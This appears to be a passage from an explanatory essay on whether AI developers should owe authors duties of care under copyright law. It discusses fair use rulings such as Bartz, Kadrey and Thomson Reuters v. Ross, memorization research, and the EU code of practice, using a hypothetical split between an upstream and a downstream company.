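Yew has since taken up the same concern in relation to the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. *Red-Teaming AI Policy: A Taxonomy of Avoision and the EU AI Act* (2025), written with Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, is about "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion" that means arranging conduct so that it falls outside a rule. "Red-teaming" here means looking for weaknesses in a law as an adversary would. Dividing the work between Company A and Company B raises the same problem in copyright law.

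## The proposed duties of care and how fair use decisions compare

Yew and Hadfield-Menell propose that developers of general-purpose models should owe authors a duty to monitor training and a duty to evaluate downstream uses of the model. These duties would apply regardless of who builds the final product. Company A would have to find out what its model retains of Ariana Grande's recordings, and whether another company could use the model to generate music that competes with hers.

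### How the duties could enter copyright law

Duties of care come from negligence law, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Copyright infringement is formally subject to strict liability, but Yew and Hadfield-Menell cite scholars who argue that fair use makes it work more like negligence. If those scholars are right, a judge could consider a developer's care under existing law.

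The duties could become part of the fair use analysis. A developer would assess which aspects of an author's expression the model may have captured in training, and monitor for applications that could harm the author's market. Monitoring for market harm closely fits the fourth fair use factor. Yew and Hadfield-Menell don't say how much memorization would be too much, or whether a developer that did no checks would lose the defence altogether.

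They also suggest using the duties to establish secondary liability. Developers have little incentive to record whose works are in an enormous dataset, and such records could help an author prove access. Oversight of downstream uses would also make it easier to link Company A to Company B's conduct. This route looks much weaker after *Cox v. Sony*, because a developer that neglects its duties has only failed to prevent infringement. But *Cox* also removes one reason to avoid testing. Under the old rule, a company that discovered its model could reproduce Grande's songs might have had the knowledge needed for a contributory claim against it. That discovery could still hurt the company in a direct claim, since US courts can award higher damages for wilful infringement.

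Yew and Hadfield-Menell want a lighter standard for public-interest researchers than for commercial developers, so that the duties don't stop researchers from assessing models. This standard makes sense for someone who trains a small model to study memorization. Extending it to every non-commercial developer would be riskier, because a company could then build its product on a model that a non-profit had trained under the lighter standard.

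### Testing whether a model can imitate artists

Yew and Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote an early study that shows what a downstream evaluation might involve. Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested the 2022 model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*. They argued that copyright liability should take account of what a model can do, because multiple training processes obscure the connection between the data and the finished system.

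The researchers chose 70 living artists who published or sold work online and had more than 100 images in the training dataset. They prompted the model for "Artwork from" each artist, then used CLIP, which measures how well images match text, to identify the artist. The possible labels were the 70 artists and three generic descriptions. CLIP identified the right artist 81.0% of the time on average, compared with 8.6% when the researchers used random names instead.

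In a second experiment, they compared one real image by each artist with ten imitations of that artist and 690 imitations of the others. The real image was significantly closer to the artist's own imitations for 63 of the 70 artists. But when the researchers assigned the real images to artists at random, about 16 of the 70 comparisons were still significant, so a positive result for one artist is much weaker evidence than the overall difference.

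Another weakness of the first experiment is that Stable Diffusion itself uses a CLIP encoder to interpret prompts, so the high score may partly reflect two related systems associating the same name with the same kind of image. Copyright also doesn't protect style, so a recognisable imitation may copy nothing protected. Casper and colleagues say they don't intend the method to automate findings of infringement.

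This kind of test takes few resources and no further training, but it requires a system that already produces images or music. Company A has only a model that turns songs into vectors. To carry out the second duty, it would have to build a generator or fine-tune the model as a customer might, which is closer to the experiment in which fine-tuning led a model to reproduce books it had memorized.

### Bartz and Kadrey

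In the three main US fair use decisions on AI training, the judges considered where the works came from and what the finished systems did. A developer would investigate the same things under the proposed duties of care. But none of the decisions imposes such a duty, and none concerns a model that one company pre-trained and another fine-tuned.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training language models on books was fair use. He considered the source of the books separately and ruled that fair use did not cover the pirated copies that Anthropic had acquired and kept in a central library, as Kochetkov (2026) explains in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*.

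Alsup also considered the models' outputs. He assumed, as the plaintiffs alleged, that the models retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books. But the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing text had reached users, and Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public. Alsup said the case would have been different if users had received infringing outputs.

Anthropic could rely on that filter because it both trained the model and ran the service. If Company A hands its model to Company B, Company B decides whether to filter the outputs. Company A could therefore find it harder to rely on *Bartz* than a company that does everything itself, whereas Yew and Hadfield-Menell expect dividing the work to be an advantage.

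Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The settlement shows how expensive it can be to acquire works unlawfully. Because it does not release claims over infringing outputs, it does not indicate what an upstream developer might owe for a melody generated later.

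Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after *Bartz*. Meta's position is closer to Company A's, because it lets other companies download its Llama models and build on them. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he put much more weight on market harm. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of those books copied protected expression. The authors lost largely because they had presented no meaningful evidence of this harm, known as market dilution, and Chhabria stressed that his ruling covered only those thirteen authors.

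Chhabria also examined whether Llama could reproduce the authors' books. Even with prompts designed to extract text, an expert could not get it to generate more than about 50 words from any of them. The second duty would produce this sort of evidence, but for everything in the training data rather than only those authors' books. He also considered Meta's use of pirated libraries as part of his analysis of training, whereas Alsup had treated the downloads as a separate use.

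Arguing market dilution could help Grande against an upstream developer like Company A. She would have to show that Company A's training enabled a flood of music that damaged the market for hers, but not that Company B's system had copied a particular song. She would still need evidence of the damage, and lost sales may be difficult to trace to one pre-trained model.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

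The first appellate decision on AI training and fair use came on September 29, 2026. It concerned Ross Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. Ross used the headnotes in training, but its system returned only passages from the opinions, which nobody owns.

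In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025), reversing much of his 2023 decision, which had left fair use for a jury. He found harm to the market for legal research and to a potential market for AI training data, according to Ballard Spahr (2025). The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld his judgment.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for protection and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to build a direct competitor. She described training as an "intermediate step" towards that product and "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone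 else's editorial* (2026).

The decision is hard to reconcile with Yew and Hadfield-Menell's simple starting test, under which training doesn't infringe if the outputs don't. Ross's outputs contained none of Westlaw's expression, but its training still infringed. The court considered what product the training was for and what market that product entered. Company A therefore can't assume that its copying is fair because it produces only vectors. It could still distinguish itself from Ross, which trained the system for its own product and advertised that product against Westlaw. The court did not have to decide whether an upstream developer is responsible for a competing product that someone else makes.

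Ross also divided part of the work between companies, hiring LegalEase Solutions to write about 25,000 training memos. LegalEase and its subcontractor used thousands of headnotes to write the questions in the memos, and the judgment covers 2,243 of those headnotes. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for the contractors' copying, so the court didn't rule on the point. The concession suggests that outsourcing data preparation may offer little protection when the contractor works to the developer's order, but Company A differs from LegalEase because it makes a general model before it knows what its customers will build.

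Mills reports that the court ruled out fair use wherever a licensing market for training data exists or is emerging. Montgomery-Reeves states a narrower holding that also depends on the direct competition and the similar purpose. The court noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, but according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect parties to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

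### The Copyright Office and the OpenAI litigation

The US Copyright Office's position is closer to the two duties than any of these rulings. In a May 2025 report on generative AI training, it concluded that training is not automatically fair use and that each case requires analysis under all four factors. It said that compiling a dataset or training a model is rarely the ultimate purpose, so courts should also consider the overall use. It also said that effective guardrails against protected material in outputs would make the third factor, the amount copied, weigh less heavily against the developer. This approach gives developers a reason to test and restrict their models even without a formal duty.

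The Office also considered what happens when one party transfers a model to another. Like Lemley and Cooper, it thought a company in Company B's position could infringe just by copying a model whose weights contain protected works, unless fair use excused the copying. But the report doesn't bind courts, and the US government has since supported OpenAI's fair use position in litigation in New York.

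That litigation combines lawsuits by news organisations and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both companies have asked Judge Stein to decide fair use without a trial. Microsoft argues that training the model behind its Copilot assistant was fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of November 2, 2026, the judge had not ruled on fair use and publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works.

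Outside parties disagree about how much Stein should consider beyond training. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which supports neither side, argues that a court should judge whether training is transformative by the outputs a model produces under realistic conditions. Sag would treat the use of pirated sources as a question of market harm, not as a separate use, and he thinks individual copyright claims are poorly suited to addressing market dilution. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use and that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

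The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, by contrast considers the training of ChatGPT's models likely to be fair use, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. A court that took this view would judge the training and the later product separately, which would suit Company A. Sag's approach would give Company A less certainty, since its defence could depend on how the model behaves after someone has turned it into a product.

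### Judging a developer's design choices

Wei and colleagues propose a more precise version of the duty to monitor training. They define "fair learning" as a training regime that does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data. An author suing a developer would first show that the developer copied the work. The developer, which has the data and expertise, would then have to show that its training choices did not contribute substantially to memorization, and the author could challenge gaps in its analysis. Finally, the court would decide how much memorization is too much, and could adjust that threshold to favour innovation or copyright owners. If the developer refused to disclose its choices, the court could presume that they led to infringement.

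They demonstrate this with Pythia, an open model trained on 22 datasets. The creators of the training data repeated some material, such as Wikipedia, up to three times and randomly held some documents out of training. This let Wei and colleagues compare similar documents that the model had and hadn't seen. The differences in memorization were small, so repeating a document a few times had little effect. The *New York Times* alleges that its articles received extra weight in training, but the Pythia result suggests that extra weight alone wouldn't prove memorization.

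Wei and colleagues then used a statistical model to predict the effect of leaving out each dataset. Most removals would have made little difference, because the other datasets contained similar text. Collections of legal and medical texts were exceptions. The analysis uses only 22 data points and shows correlation, not cause, so the researchers recommend using it to choose which experiments to run.

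The proposal suits divided training because it would apply to Company A before Company B had built anything. But if many choices each add a little memorization, Company A might show that no single choice mattered much, even though its model could reproduce Grande's songs. A court would have to judge the training as a whole to avoid this. The test also does little to address market harm from downstream products, which was the purpose of Yew and Hadfield-Menell's second duty.

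### The EU code of practice

The EU relies on obligations that apply before anyone sues. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories to its copyright chapter commit to technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material and to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms. Providers of open-source models can instead warn users against such uses in the documentation.

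These commitments on outputs apply whether the signatory builds the model into its own system or supplies it to another company. Company A could not avoid them by having Company B produce the melody generator, so the code addresses the problem of divided training more directly than anything else discussed here. But signatories do not have to measure what a model has memorized or evaluate every likely use, and Company B might be able to remove Company A's safeguards when it fine-tunes the model.

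The code also gives authors less than a duty of care would, because they can complain to a signatory's contact point but have no right under the code to damages if the company has been careless. Kochetkov analysed forty laws, rulings and policy documents, mainly from the EU and US, and found no general duty for developers to acknowledge to authors that their works had been used in training. The published summary is owners' only routine source of information on whether a company respected their opt-outs, and its level of detail suits regulators better than individual authors.

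### The burden on small and open developers

Broad duties could favour the largest companies, which can afford lawyers, record-keeping and repeated testing. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes this argument against California's AB 412, a bill that would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they train on. In a June 2026 Techdirt post, he writes that developers have no machine-readable list of copyrighted works to check against and that the bill would entrench the biggest AI companies.

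Yew and Hadfield-Menell do not ask for a complete list, and a duty to take reasonable steps could depend on a developer's resources. Casper and colleagues' method also shows that some evaluations take few resources. The second duty is harder to limit for a developer that publishes a model openly, because it can't know who will use the model or for what. A workable rule might require tests for a few foreseeable uses, such as melody completion for a music model. Without such a limit, a small developer might find it safer not to publish, while a large company could keep its model behind a paid service and monitor its customers.

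### Uses that copyright may not reach

Yew and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that even well-designed duties would leave some authors without a remedy. Developers of autocomplete and image classification systems depend on people's work but, like the developer of the genre classifier, may owe those people nothing under copyright. Yew and Hadfield-Menell suggest that competition law may address some of these harms better, partly because authors would not have to litigate fair use case by case. They still think copyright matters because it was among the first laws used against generative AI in the US, and it can shape developers' incentives until more suitable rules exist.

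*Ross* suggests that copyright may reach somewhat further than Yew and Hadfield-Menell expected. Ross's search engine generated no expression, but Thomson Reuters won because it competed with the source of its training material. A photographer whose pictures helped train an image classifier would have a harder case, since the classifier doesn't compete with the photographs. The photographer might still claim a lost licensing fee if courts accept that a market for such training data exists.
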